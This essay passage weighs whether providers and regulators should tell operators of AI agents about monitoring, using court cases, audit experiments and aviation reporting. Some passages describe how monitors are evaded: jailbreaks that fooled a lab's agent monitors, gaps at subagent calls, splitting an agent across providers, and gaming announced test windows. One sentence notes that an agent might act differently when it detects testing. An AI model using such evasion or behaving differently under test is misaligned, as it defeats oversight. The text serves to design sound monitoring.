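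Smaller omissions can also cause trouble. In February 2025 a customer noticed that Microsoft's privacy page no longer included a 30-day limit on storing prompts, and asked on a public forum whether the limit still applied (Simon, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Two days later a Microsoft employee replied that it did (Vikram Singh, 2025). A bank's own privacy notices may depend on this limit, so the bank shouldn't have to rely on a forum post to confirm it.

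Finally, a provider may add a monitoring method after telling operators how it monitors them. In November 2024 Microsoft added AI review of prompts and outputs to its data page and recorded the change in a log at the bottom. A customer who had read the page in October would not have known about the change unless they checked again or heard about it elsewhere.

Whether a change in monitoring needs fresh notice should depend on how it affects the operator. If the provider switches to a more accurate classifier that reads the same data for the same purpose, the original notice is probably enough. If it starts storing data that it used to discard, or lets people read what only software read before, it should tell the operator first. OpenAI's terms require advance written notice to affected customers with an exemption if the company decides that a model no longer qualifies, even when it is investigating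 a severe risk.

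## Arguments for and against telling operators

Providers publish their monitoring terms by choice, and a regulator that gets a bank's logs from the provider may not tell the bank. There are good arguments both for giving operators a right to notice and for secrecy. They conflict less than they seem to, because most arguments for notice concern the existence and scope of monitoring, while most arguments for secrecy concern its timing and detection rules.

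### Fairness

A monitoring body can suspend an agent or fine its operator for what it finds. Punishing people under rules they had no chance to learn is unfair, which is a good reason to publish the rules but not obviously a reason to tell operators about the monitoring. A driver, for example, needs to know the speed limit but may have no right to know where the cameras are.

However, rules for agents are often vague until someone enforces them. If a provider bans "abuse", the bank may not find out what that covers until a classifier flags its refund agent. Monitoring can also burden an operator that breaks no rules. If the bank had known that outsiders could read its meeting transcripts, it might have kept the meeting agent out of takeover talks.

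The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) distinguishes knowing a rule from knowing about monitoring. Bărbulescu worked for a private company that banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed a copy of the ban. In July 2007 the company recorded his Yahoo Messenger conversations for nine days. When it then asked about his internet use, he said it was for work. The company showed him a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, and later dismissed him.

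He had also signed a notice about a colleague's dismissal for personal use, but he may have signed it after the recording began. The court ruled by 11 votes to six that Romania had not adequately protected his right to respect for his private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company warned him that it might monitor his messages. A warning counts as prior notice only if it comes before the monitoring starts, and it should normally make clear what kind of monitoring to expect.

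A warning alone would not necessarily have made the employer's conduct acceptable, because notice was only one of six factors. The others included how intrusive the monitoring was, whether the employer had a good reason for it and whether a milder method would have worked.

### Why companies get less protection

The bank can't simply claim the same rights as Bărbulescu because, unlike an employee, it has no private life. An employee is also legally subordinate to the employer, which could abuse its power, while a large bank can negotiate with its provider or find another.

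Article 8 also protects the home and correspondence, and this extends partly to companies. According to DLA Piper's *CEDU and tax audits* (2025), "home" includes the premises where a business has its seat. In *Italgomme v. Italy*, a group of businesses complained that tax inspectors had entered their premises and demanded a wide range of records. The court ruled for the businesses in its *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025).

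But the European Court of Human Rights also accepted that safeguards apply less strictly to tax audits, partly because an audit complements the taxpayer's own duty to give accurate information. An operator that had to declare its agents' tools and permissions would be in a similar position. Italian law also gave homes more protection than businesses, requiring inspectors to have serious signs of a violation and a public prosecutor's approval before entering a home.

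The Convention also binds states, not private companies, so the court in Bărbulescu's case had to decide whether Romania had protected him from his employer. A bank could more easily make a human rights claim against a regulator than against its model provider, where it would probably have to rely mainly on its contract.

The employees whose conversations appear in the bank's transcripts have their own rights, so the case for notice is stronger for the meeting agent than for the payment agent, which mostly handles invoices.

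### Downstream duties

UK data protection law requires organisations to tell people how and why they use their personal information. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the danger of "invisible processing", in which people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights over it. Suppose the bank's provider stores customers' refund complaints and lets its staff read the ones its classifiers flag. The bank can't tell customers about this unless the provider has told it.

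The provider may have its own duty to tell the bank's customers, because the duty to be open applies even to organisations with no direct relationship with the people concerned. But it usually can't contact those customers, and few of them would look for a page on its website.

The bank could instead add a catch-all sentence to its privacy notice, such as "our suppliers may check for misuse", without finding out whether any of them do. This would hardly help a customer decide whether to mention an illness in a complaint. The ICO also expects organisations to have a clear purpose for using information and warns against defining purposes too broadly.

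This is probably the strongest argument for notice, because it doesn't depend on guessing how operators will behave. It justifies telling the bank what data the provider collects, why, and who reads it, but not when the provider will run a test. It is also weak for an agent that handles no personal information.

### Deterrence

An operator tempted to break a rule weighs the benefit against how likely it thinks it is to get caught, so monitoring that it doesn't know about can't deter it.

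In the earlier example, a bank could save $200,000 by understating an agent's risk, the penalty was $1 million, and honesty was cheaper if the chance of a check exceeded one in five. Suppose the regulator secretly checks 30% of declarations but the bank believes it checks 5%. The bank expects a penalty of only $50,000, so it lies. The regulator will catch three in ten banks that lie, but it could have prevented the lies by announcing the true rate, which would have raised the expected penalty to $300,000.

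The same arithmetic can also be a reason to say less. If the regulator can check only 2% of declarations and banks believe it checks 25%, publishing the rate would encourage them to lie. The regulator could announce that it checks declarations without saying how often. This may not work for long, because banks talk to each other and can estimate the rate from published penalties.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent mistakes, because a bank that doesn't know its refund agent is approving false claims can't decide to stop. Secret monitoring can find such mistakes as well as known monitoring can, but somebody must then tell the bank. Field studies are needed to measure how much telling operators they are monitored changes deliberate misconduct.

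### Cooperation

Operators learn about some problems that no outsider can see, such as a supplier's phone call about a missing payment. They may report these sooner to a body they trust, and they are unlikely to trust one they catch reading their records in secret. These problems include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Regulators will therefore not learn of many near misses unless operators report them.

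A sceptic could reply that the bank's willingness to report faults depends much more on what happens to the bank afterwards. A bank that expects a fine for every fault has good reason to keep quiet, however open the regulator is about its monitoring. The US nuclear regulator is lenient towards plants that find their own faults, and this probably does more for cooperation than any notice of monitoring would.

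This seems right, but secret monitoring can undermine a lenient reporting rule. Suppose the bank reports a fault the day after the regulator secretly discovers it. The regulator might refuse to treat the fault as self-reported, and the bank could not know whether it had reported in time. A simple solution is to credit the bank for anything it reports before the regulator raises it.

There is some evidence that customers dislike finding out afterwards. Anthropic soon apologised for the invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and made them visible. But one case is little evidence of whether notice makes operators report faults sooner, so this argument is weaker than the one from downstream duties.

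### Correction

Suppose the provider's classifier flags the refund agent for approving 40 identically worded claims in one day. This looks like fraud, but the bank may know that its staff gave customers a template after a card machine failed. If the provider suspends the bank's account without saying why, the provider may never hear the explanation.

Even an accurate monitor could make many such mistakes, because most operators are honest. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are running frauds, and the monitor catches 90% of the fraudulent customers but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag nine fraudulent customers and about 100 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged customers will be honest.

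Chan and colleagues suggest in *Visibility into AI Agents* that users could have a person review any action that impedes their agent. UK law gives people a similar right to contest important automated decisions about them. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a potential tenant using incorrect information. If the agent drew on a vast number of data sets, the error could be hard to find and fix. The UK right belongs to individuals, so a bank that loses access to its model would need an equivalent right in its contract.

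The nine fraudulent customers would receive an explanation too, and could use it to avoid detection next time. The provider can reduce this problem by describing the finding without revealing the detection rule. If the provider mentions 40 identical claims, an honest bank can explain them, though a fraudster will learn to vary the wording. That drawback is usually worth accepting when about 100 honest customers need the explanation.

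Operators can correct errors only if they are told of the findings, and a monitoring body could tell them even if it had monitored in secret. But it would have to disclose more than the findings that led to a suspension, because a false alarm that nobody mentions could count against the bank at its next risk assessment.

### Restraint

A body that monitors in secret may look at things it has no good reason to see, and operators can't complain about an intrusion they don't know about. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use their access for unjustified surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through one company.

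Italy's tax inspections show how wide such powers can become. The law let revenue police enter business premises "at any time", and Italy's highest court had ruled that inspectors didn't have to give reasons. Many of the authorisations in the *Italgomme* case gave no reason beyond a wish to obtain tax evidence. The European Court of Human Rights objected to this unfettered discretion, and in December 2025 it applied the same reasoning to further inspections, according to Law and Pluralism's *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy* (2025).

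Yet those businesses knew about the inspections, because the inspectors were on their premises. Notice did not prevent overreach in a later case about bank records either. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Privacy and tax information powers*, banks told two Italian taxpayers that the tax authority had requested their account details and transaction histories, and that they would comply. The court still ruled against Italy. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre attributes the ruling to the authority's broad discretion and the lack of independent oversight beforehand or an effective remedy afterwards.

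Notice does little to restrain a monitoring body if the operator has nowhere to take a complaint. A judge who had to approve each request could protect a bank better than an email telling it that the regulator had already taken its logs. But a judge sees mainly what the regulator chooses to present, and the bank is more likely to notice that a request about refunds also took in payroll files. Restraining the monitoring body well requires both independent review and notice, though the notice can sometimes come later.

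Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) criticises the court's ruling on bank records in *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026) for obstructing tax enforcement. The campaign group fairly points out that the tax authority wanted financial records, which are less sensitive than medical files or private messages. But the ruling calls for specific rules on access and effective independent review. Italy could satisfy both and still let its tax authority see bank records, though probably more slowly.

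### The case for secrecy

An operator that knows exactly how monitoring works can avoid it. GovAI reports that when METR examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. The monitoring also missed activity outside Claude Code and calls to subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work. Anyone who knew about these gaps could have exploited them. Chan and colleagues add that a malicious operator could build an agent from several companies' systems, so that no single company saw enough to become suspicious.

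Notice can also lead operators to behave well only when someone is watching. If the bank knew that its regulator sampled refunds in the first week of each month, it could put its best reviewers on duty that week. The regulator would then underestimate the failure rate for the rest of the month and might put the agent in too low a tier.

Finally, telling people they are watched can ruin an investigation. The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had recorded significant losses for several months, and its manager suspected theft. The company told staff about visible cameras at the entrances and exits but not about hidden ones aimed at the checkouts. After ten days it had identified the employees responsible, and dismissed them.

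Five of the employees complained that Spanish law required the company to tell them about the cameras first. The court found, by 14 votes to three, no violation of their right to private life, according to *EIT* (2019), a notice from the Finnish Bar Association (Asianajajaliitto). The losses suggested that several people were involved, so telling any member of staff might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The cameras covered an area open to the public, and only three people watched the recordings before the employees learned about them.

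The ruling does not give employers a general right to film in secret. The court called transparency "fundamental" and said that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could justify not giving prior notice. The slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough. The employees could also have complained to Spain's data protection agency, which could fine the company for failing to inform them.

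The two cases involved monitoring of similar length, but they differed in what the employer watched and why:

| | *Bărbulescu v. Romania* | *López Ribalda v. Spain* |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer watched | The content of private messages | Checkouts open to the public |
| Reason | Risks that the court called theoretical | Months of losses and suspected theft by several people |
| Length | Nine days | Ten days |
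| Notice | A ban on personal use, with no clear prior warning of monitoring | Visible cameras disclosed, hidden ones not |
| Outcome | Violation, 11 to six | No violation, 14 to three |

By analogy, a regulator with good evidence that managers were using the payment agent to steal could reasonably get the agent's logs from the provider without telling the bank. The regulator could not justify the same secrecy if it only wanted to see how well refund agents were working.

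### The ban on tipping off

Under anti-money-laundering law, a bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report this to the authorities without telling the customer. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. A customer who heard about the report could move the money or destroy evidence.

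The ban is sometimes a good model for monitoring agents, but it doesn't support hiding a whole monitoring programme from operators. It keeps a particular report secret, while the fact that banks monitor transactions is public knowledge. The ban can also harm innocent customers. If a bank holds a customer's payment because of a mistaken suspicion, it may be unable to explain the delay, and the customer may have no chance to correct the mistake.

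Alerts about AI agents raise the same problem. The systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have designed for business customers send alerts to the customer. This works well if an outsider is using a bank's agent with a stolen login. But if the bank's managers are running the fraud, the alert may warn them. A provider needs a different procedure when it suspects the operator.

### Disclosing some parts and withholding others

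A sensible compromise is to disclose that monitoring exists and what it covers, but to withhold test dates and detection rules. For the parts of a notice described earlier, the defaults might be:

| Part | What to tell the operator | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, purpose and data covered | Everything, before monitoring starts | Nothing, except under a suspicion exception |
| Methods | Whether software or people read the data | Detection rules and thresholds |
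| Timing | Whether monitoring is continuous or occasional | The dates of tests and inspections |
| Findings | What the monitor found, promptly | The rule that produced the finding |
| Possible consequences | Everything, in advance | Nothing |

This would give the bank enough information to write its privacy notices and decide which agents to run on the provider's service, but not enough to prepare for a particular test or keep its agents just below a threshold.

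A persistent attacker could still work out some of the rules. If every alert arrives within seconds, the attacker can submit slightly different claims and see which ones the monitor flags. The provider could make this harder by sending less urgent alerts in a daily batch, but it should still report a stolen login immediately, because a day's delay could cost an honest operator a lot of money.

Exceptions for secret investigations should be narrow. A standard based on *López Ribalda* would require a regulator to have reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and a specific reason to think that notice would ruin the investigation. It would also limit which records the regulator takes and for how long. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third-party adjudicator could approve access to records that identify particular users. The same adjudicator could approve secrecy and set its end date.

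On that date, the regulator would tell the bank what it had read, why, and what it had found. It should do this even if it found nothing, because operators it wrongly suspected would otherwise never learn of the intrusion. Some investigations take years, so the adjudicator could extend the secrecy, but the regulator should have to justify each extension.

Sometimes the regulator could tell one trusted person at the start. In *López Ribalda*, the European Trade Union Confederation argued that even when an employer need not inform workers, it should notify and consult their representatives. The supermarket's union representative saw the recordings before the employees knew about them. A regulator that suspected the bank's payments team could inform the head of internal audit. If it suspected the bank's most senior managers, telling anybody at the bank might be unsafe.

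Model providers should probably not have the same exception. A provider has commercial interests and doesn't have to get a judge's approval, so it could too easily describe curiosity about a customer as suspicion. If it finds signs of a serious crime, it can report them to the authorities and let them decide whether to investigate in secret.

### Whether published risk tiers help bad actors

Publishing risk tiers could show bad actors where monitoring is light. If anyone can read that staff check every payment but only a sample of refunds, a fraudster may target refunds.

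This matters less when tiers reflect the stakes, because the least-monitored agents then give a fraudster the least to steal. Suppose a fraudster could get $50,000 out of the payment agent with a fake invoice, and reviewers catch 80% of fake invoices. Ignoring penalties, the fraudster can expect to gain $10,000 per attempt. A fake refund claim worth $200, with a 1% chance of being caught, has an expected gain of $198. The fraudster would have to submit 51 refund claims to gain as much as from one fake invoice.

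An AI agent could write those claims in minutes, so needing many attempts is not much of an obstacle. Baseline checks help. If the bank checks 1% of refunds at random, it has about a 40% chance of examining at least one of the 51 fake claims, and over 99% if there are 500. A reviewer who recognises one can then search for similar ones. Random checks are unlikely to catch a single disastrous action, but they work fairly well against large numbers of small thefts, which light monitoring is most likely to attract.

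Combining records can catch people who try to stay under a published threshold. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. The bank could similarly add up refunds by customer and address without reading the complaints.

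The baseline has to be reasonably hard to fool, though. GovAI warns that when developers divide activity between cheap and strong monitors, their sorting rules may mistakenly send dangerous activity to a weak one. A fraudster who knew how to fool the weak monitor could do a lot of damage in a low tier. The bank could make this riskier for the fraudster by also sending a small random share of low-tier activity to the strong monitor.

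Keeping the tiers secret would achieve little. Operators have to know their agents' tiers to keep the right records, and outsiders can guess that an agent that sends money is monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings.

Secrecy would also make it harder to hold the regulator to account. In *Italgomme*, the Italian government said that its inspectors chose businesses by their type, size and risk. The European Court of Human Rights pointed out that nobody could check this without public information about which premises inspectors had and hadn't visited over time. A regulator of AI agents could publish its criteria in advance and report at the end of each year how many operators it had examined in each tier and industry. Neither would reveal whom it planned to examine next.

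Gaps in monitoring need more secrecy than tiers do, at least for a while. A low tier still carries some chance of detection, but a bad actor who finds a complete gap can be confident that nobody is watching. But the public needs to know about gaps to judge how well a company monitors its agents. A monitoring body should usually wait until a gap is closed before publishing it, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It should also set a deadline for publication, so that nobody can keep a gap secret permanently to avoid embarrassment.

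## How organisations behave when they know they are watched

No field experiment seems to have tested how operators of AI agents respond to being told they are monitored. The closest evidence comes from villages, taxpayers, factories and airlines that knew somebody was checking on them. In general, warning people about a real check deters some misconduct, but people who know exactly when a check will happen may behave well only on that day.

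### Villages expecting an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, 283 villages in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would definitely check their project and read out the findings at a public meeting.

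Engineers dug samples from each finished road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's reported spending to work out how much money was missing. In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and it was only 4.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis.

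The warning seems to have caused the reduction, because the effect was about the same whether auditors visited during construction or only after the engineers had finished measuring. In the second case, the audit could only have affected the measurements if the village knew about it in advance. However, the other villages presumably knew that an audit was possible, so the experiment compared a small chance of an audit with a certain one. It can't show how villages would have behaved if nobody had told them about audits.

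Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because audits rarely led to punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which don't prove theft. The warning worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing spending there fell to an estimated 6%.

In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30%. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken suspects that nepotism partly replaced theft, though officials may simply have trusted their relatives to work hard. A regulator that tells a bank it will examine supplier payments should probably examine refunds too, in case misconduct moves there.

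The audits cost about $335 per village and produced an estimated net benefit of about $250. The experiment tested only a 4% and a 100% chance of an audit, so a chance of 25% or 50% might have achieved most of the benefit for much less money. The experiment was also short, and villages audited every year might learn to bribe the auditors.

### Taxpayers expecting a close examination

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers to warn them that it would closely examine their next tax returns and might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department compared them with about 3,400 similar taxpayers who got no letter.

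*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) reports that, among people with incomes up to $100,000, those who got the letter paid on average $87 more state tax than the comparison group. The sample included unusually many people with low incomes or business income. Adjusting for this reduced the increase to $41, which was not statistically significant, but the balance due at filing, a more precise measure, still showed a statistically significant increase of $51.

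The letter had much more effect on people who could easily hide income. It raised payments by $186 among those with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax in instalments, and by $36 among everyone else in this income range. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found no statistically significant effect in the same experiment on people without such income. By analogy, warning operators about monitoring may have the most effect where a regulator has no independent record to compare with what they report.

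Surprisingly, Blumenthal and colleagues found that the tax reported by people with incomes above $100,000 fell sharply relative to the comparison group. Coleman more cautiously describes a mixed reaction with little net effect on taxes. The average fall was $288, with a standard error of almost $2,500, so it could easily be chance. A test less sensitive to extreme incomes did detect a decrease. But 21% of the high earners who got the letter declared additions to their taxable income, compared with 13% of those who didn't.

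Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that the high earners treated the audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to bargain has a reason to start with a low figure. A large bank with good lawyers might likewise respond to monitoring by arguing for the lowest risk tier it can defend. This is another reason for a regulator to ask only for facts and work out the tier itself.

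The department also tried friendlier approaches. It offered 3,448 other taxpayers a special helpline, but only 14% called, and the offer had no measurable effect on the tax they paid. A letter explaining that most people pay honestly had a modest positive effect. Banks may respond differently from taxpayers, but these results give little support to the idea that offering help is enough to secure cooperation.

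People also learn from being audited. *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm, found that participants became more honest after audits that detected much of their undeclared income, and less honest after audits that missed it. Announcing weak monitoring could therefore backfire. If a regulator examined the bank's payment agent and missed an obvious fault, the bank might conclude that it had little to fear.

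### A public monitoring calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to decide whether counties meet national limits on particulate pollution. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run daily but only $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many monitors therefore ran every sixth day, on a calendar that the EPA published in advance.

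*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six. Pollution was on average 1.6% higher when the monitors were off. There was no such gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor closed. This is good evidence that the monitoring schedule caused the gap.

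The gap was much larger than average in places that had more to lose. It was over 7% in counties where the previous month's particulate level had exceeded the annual limit. With a gap that size, the true average would be almost 6% higher than the monitors recorded, which could be enough to hide a violation.

Local governments seem to have played a part. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on days with bad air, and they were about 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. That difference accounts for roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Gaps also tended to be larger in counties where many people worked in wood product manufacturing. Those factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can probably move work between days more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock.

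Polluters apparently cut back on monitored days without polluting more on the others. The EPA's monitoring calendar therefore probably didn't make the air worse, but it made the agency's measurements misleading. A bank that added reviewers only in the weeks its regulator sampled would mislead the regulator in the same way.

More frequent monitoring narrowed the gap. Around sites that ran every third day, it was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random dates are an alternative, but staff have to visit these monitors to collect filters, so somebody in local government might learn the dates and pass them on. Zou favours continuous monitors, which leave no unwatched days. In China, real-time monitors led officials to enforce pollution rules more actively and reduced pollution overall, according to *Informed Enforcement*.

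But a continuous monitor is useful only while it is on. Local governments run many of the US air monitors themselves, and some people suspect that one in Jersey City was switched off deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. In *What's Missing in Environmental Self-Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou developed a test for such shutdowns that checks whether monitors stop working on days when the local government has forecast bad air. A regulator could similarly check whether gaps in a bank's logs coincide with its agents' riskiest work.

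### Unannounced inspections

US workplace safety law avoids the problem with the EPA's calendar by keeping the date of an inspection secret. Employers know that inspectors may come, what the rules are and what the penalties are. OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections* bans advance notice except in four situations:

- Workers are in imminent danger, and the employer needs to act quickly.
- The inspection is best done after hours or needs special preparation.
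- The inspectors need particular people to be present.
- The local OSHA director decides that notice would make the inspection more effective.

Even then, inspectors can normally give no more than 24 hours' notice. Anyone who tips off an employer without permission can face a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both.

The exceptions would make sense for agents too. An inspector who arrives at the bank unannounced may find that the only engineer who understands the payment agent is on holiday. A day's notice would solve this and leave the bank little time to rebuild its controls. The bank could still change an agent's settings in that time.

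The California study found that random inspections reduced injuries, but it didn't compare surprise visits with announced ones, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from surprise.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently made more of its foreign inspections unannounced. It rarely warned American factories before an inspection but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). In May 2025 the agency said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot programme in India and China (Eglovitch and Mezher, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*, 2025). It made more unannounced drug inspections in those two countries in the 2026 financial year than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced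 foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

The FDA argues that weeks of warning before an inspection let companies falsify records or hide violations. It also found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign factories had been warned. This is good evidence that foreign factories need inspecting, but it shows little about the effect of surprise, because foreign factories may be worse or the agency may choose riskier ones to visit. Comparing announced and unannounced visits to similar factories would be much more informative.

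Surprise also achieves little if inspections are rare, because a company that expects no visit for years has little reason to worry about whether the visit will be announced. From 2018 to 2023 the FDA averaged 917 foreign food inspections a year, less than 5% of the target of 19,200 (Flynn, 2026, *Today's Topic*). In 2025, after staff cuts, these inspections fell to their lowest level since 2011 outside the pandemic (Waldman and Roberts, 2025, *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*).

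### Aviation's protected data

Airlines have done more than most industries to encourage people to report their own mistakes. One reason is a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

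The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, the US space agency, took over the system in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing reports and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

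A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent and not criminal, and it must not have involved an accident or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

Airlines also monitor flights with software that compares data from each flight, such as speed and altitude, with set limits and flags events such as an approach that was too fast. These monitoring programmes are voluntary in the United States, and airlines share combined data with the FAA. Under its rules, the FAA won't use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Within the airline, usually only a few trusted people can find out who was flying.

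Pilots know that the software checks every flight, so they can't prepare for a monitored one. They also have less reason to hide honest mistakes. The bank's model provider could offer something similar by checking every payment automatically and promising not to suspend the bank for faults that the bank reports and fixes. That promise shouldn't cover fraud.

It is hard to tell how much these programmes have improved safety. By the US industry's own estimate, the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Airlines expanded data monitoring in that period, but they also improved training and installed better terrain-warning systems. Nobody randomly assigned airlines to have a reporting programme. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since an increase could mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

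Organisations also have to act on the reports they collect. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come fairly close near the airport more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. The FAA had the data to see the danger but didn't act on it in time.

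The Indonesian experiment offers some randomised evidence on who should collect reports. In some villages, Olken gave residents anonymous forms for comments on the road project. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, though the effect was not statistically significant in every analysis. When neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed them out, missing spending did not fall, and the comments were more favourable. The heads had apparently given the forms to the project's supporters. An operator that controls who can report problems with its agents could also choose its supporters.

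### When the date matters

Knowing the date of a check is a problem mainly when people can still change what the inspector will see. A factory can burn less fuel on a monitored day, when the smoke from earlier days can no longer be measured. The Indonesian villages knew that an audit was coming but couldn't easily add rock to a finished road. Minnesota's letters arrived in January 1995 and concerned income from 1994, so taxpayers could only change what they reported, because they had already earned the income.

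A regulator can often announce when its inspectors will arrive, but it should hide which period they will examine until that period is over. If it tells a bank on 1 June that inspectors will arrive on 15 June to examine refunds from March, the bank can't change how it handled those refunds. But if it says they will examine refunds from the week of 15 June, the bank can add reviewers for that week.

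This works only if the bank can't alter its logs. The FDA's concern about falsified records would apply to any operator that keeps the only copy. The model provider or another outside body could hold a second copy, or just a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would expose any later change without revealing the contents.

None of these studies directly compared secret monitoring with monitoring that people knew about, so the evidence for telling people they are monitored is partly indirect. The Indonesian and Minnesotan warnings changed behaviour before any audit took place, which secret monitoring can't do. But both warnings were personal and said that a check was certain to happen. A sentence in a provider's terms of service would probably have much less effect.

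### How far this applies to operators of agents

The people in these studies mostly chose their own actions. A village official decided whether to inflate an invoice, and a taxpayer decided what to declare. The bank's managers choose the agent's model, permissions and spending limits, and how many people review its work, rather than deciding each refund. Knowing they are monitored can affect those choices, but the agent may then process 10,000 refunds without anyone at the bank thinking about the regulator.

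Deterrence should therefore work best against deliberate choices, such as understating an agent's risk or skipping approvals to save money, and less well against mistakes. In Indonesia, the prospect of an audit reduced missing spending on road projects but didn't improve inexpensive work that depends on skill, such as compacting the road. A warning might still reduce an agent's mistakes if the bank responded by paying for better controls.

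Even for deliberate misconduct, the effect may be modest. In Indonesia, audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending by about 30%. If notice reduced the number of operators making false declarations by the same proportion, 70 out of every 100 would still make them. Operators also have different incentives from village heads and taxpayers. A village head might lose an election, and a taxpayer pays any penalty personally, but a bank's shareholders would usually pay its fine. Making a named executive answerable for each agent might bring the bank's incentives closer to the taxpayer's.

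Evasion could be easier with agents than with factories. A factory needs spare capacity to move production to another day, whereas the bank could change one setting to switch its refund agent to a more expensive model for the monitored week. It could also automate the switch. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Even if the bank is honest, an agent might behave differently if it can tell when it is being tested.

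Evasion may also be easier to detect. Zou needed satellites to see what happened on unmonitored days, but an agent's ordinary records already cover those days. A regulator could compare the model, settings and number of reviewers in the monitored week with those in other weeks. It could also ask the model provider, which has its own record of which model the bank used.

A regulator could test the effect of notice on operators by copying the Minnesota experiment. It would send a specific warning to a random half of them, then use records from model providers to see which operators tightened their agents' permissions or corrected their declarations. The main difficulty is that there may be too few operators. According to Coleman, Minnesota's researchers calculated that they needed to warn about 1,600 taxpayers to reliably detect a 5% increase in tax paid, and about 700 to detect a 10% increase.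 A regulator with 400 operators could warn only 200 of them, so it would probably detect only a large effect, even if their agents took millions of actions.
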